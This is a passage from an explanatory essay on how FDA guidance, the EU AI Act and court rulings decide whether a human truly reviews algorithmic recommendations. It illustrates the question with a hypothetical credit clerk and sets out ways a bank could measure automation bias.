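To qualify, software must meet four criteria. The first excludes software that analyses medical images, so IDx-DR and mammography tools can't qualify even if doctors freely overrule them. The second and third require that the software work with medical information and support or provide recommendations to a health professional. The fourth, which Covington quotes, requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation rather than rely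 primarily on it.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version published three weeks earlier. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they built and validated the algorithm. A doctor could use this information to notice that a patient is outside the intended group, but it would be less useful for finding out why the software recommended a particular drug for that patient.

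The new guidance also changes how the FDA treats urgent decisions. Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of the language that set this rule. It now also considers time pressure and the level of automation when it assesses whether a professional can review a recommendation. These factors seem to fit better there, because a doctor who has two minutes to respond to a sepsis alert can't make much use of a ten-page explanation.

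The criterion concerns what the developer intends, so software could still be exempt even if every doctor in a hospital accepted its recommendations without reading them. Failing the criterion doesn't make the software illegal, but the developer must then satisfy the FDA's rules for devices.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

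Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on outputs automatically or too much, which it calls automation bias. This applies especially when the system gives recommendations for decisions that people make. Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with a biased model suggests that awareness may not be enough.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on how much it influences decisions. A system used in one of the Act's listed areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which would include most credit scoring.

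The EU has postponed these duties. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The second category has included medical devices.

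### A clerk who changes nothing

Suppose a bank employs a clerk to review credit scores. For each applicant she sees a score, a recommendation to lend or refuse, and the applicant's file. In a year she opens all 400 files and follows every recommendation.

| Test | Question | Closest rules | Result for the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal sign-off | Did a person approve the decision? | Article 22, read literally | The score was advice |
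| Actual influence | How far did the output determine the decision? | SCHUFA; *Loomis* | Depends on why she changed nothing |
| Ability to review | Could she have understood the output and rejected it? | FDA criterion; Article 14 | The score was advice, if she had the information, time and authority |

Requiring the clerk's sign-off is the easiest test to apply and the easiest for the bank to meet without changing anything. Requiring that she be able to review the tool's recommendations is more demanding, because the bank has to give her usable information and let her say no. But this tests only her working conditions, so the bank could pass even if she approves every recommendation without thinking.

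Only the influence test concerns what she did, and her record of 400 agreements doesn't settle whether she met it. She may have judged each file for herself and happened to agree, but this becomes harder to believe as the number of agreements grows. If clerks who work without scores disagree with the software about one applicant in ten, a clerk who judged independently would have about a 12% chance of agreeing 20 times in a row, but almost no chance of agreeing 400 times.

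She may also have disagreed about 40 applicants at first, then weighed the evidence and decided each time that the software was more likely to be right. The score was pivotal for those 40 but not decisive, because stronger evidence in the file would have changed her mind. Third, there may have been nothing in the file that could have changed her mind, in which case the score was decisive for all 400.

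A court that applied the SCHUFA ruling might not need to choose between the last two explanations, since the bank draws strongly on the score in both. But the difference matters a great deal to applicants, because a clerk who never questions the score would miss errors that a careful clerk would notice, such as a stranger's debts being attributed to an applicant.

### Evidence that an output was only advice

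The bank could use the judge-advisor design by asking the clerk to record a provisional decision before she sees the score, then counting how often she changes it afterwards.

If the bank doesn't want to do this for everyone, it could hide the score at first for a random half of its low-scoring applicants. Suppose she refuses 98% of those whose scores she can see and 70% of the others. In that case, seeing the score turned an approval into a refusal for at least 28% of low-scoring applicants. That would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the score was a minor consideration.

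To find out whether the score is decisive, the bank would have to test the clerk with files in which the score is plainly wrong. For example, it could add a few fictitious applications in which the score is low because of the debts of someone with the same name, and the documents show the mix-up. A clerk who refuses these applicants is letting the score decide. The bank should also look at what happens to clerks who overrule the software. If they have to write a long justification or miss their targets, they may not be free to disagree in practice, even if the rules allow it.

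Written reasons of the kind Justice Abrahamson wanted are also useful, but mainly if the decision-maker writes them before seeing the score or includes facts that the software lacked. Otherwise a judge can base a sentence on the score and then cite the defendant's earlier convictions as independent support. A judge's later statement that she would have passed the same sentence without the score is even weaker evidence, because she may believe it and be wrong.

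Most of this evidence describes how a clerk tends to act over many files. OQ and Loomis each wanted to know about one decision, and a switching rate can't show whether the score changed the decision for a particular applicant. That takes a record made at the time, which only the bank has. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards*, warns that reducing organisations' duty to keep such records may make violations harder for individuals to prove. She also describes the EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. It provides for human review of decisions that automated systems take or support, so a courier who loses her account can get a review without first proving that the software did more than advise.
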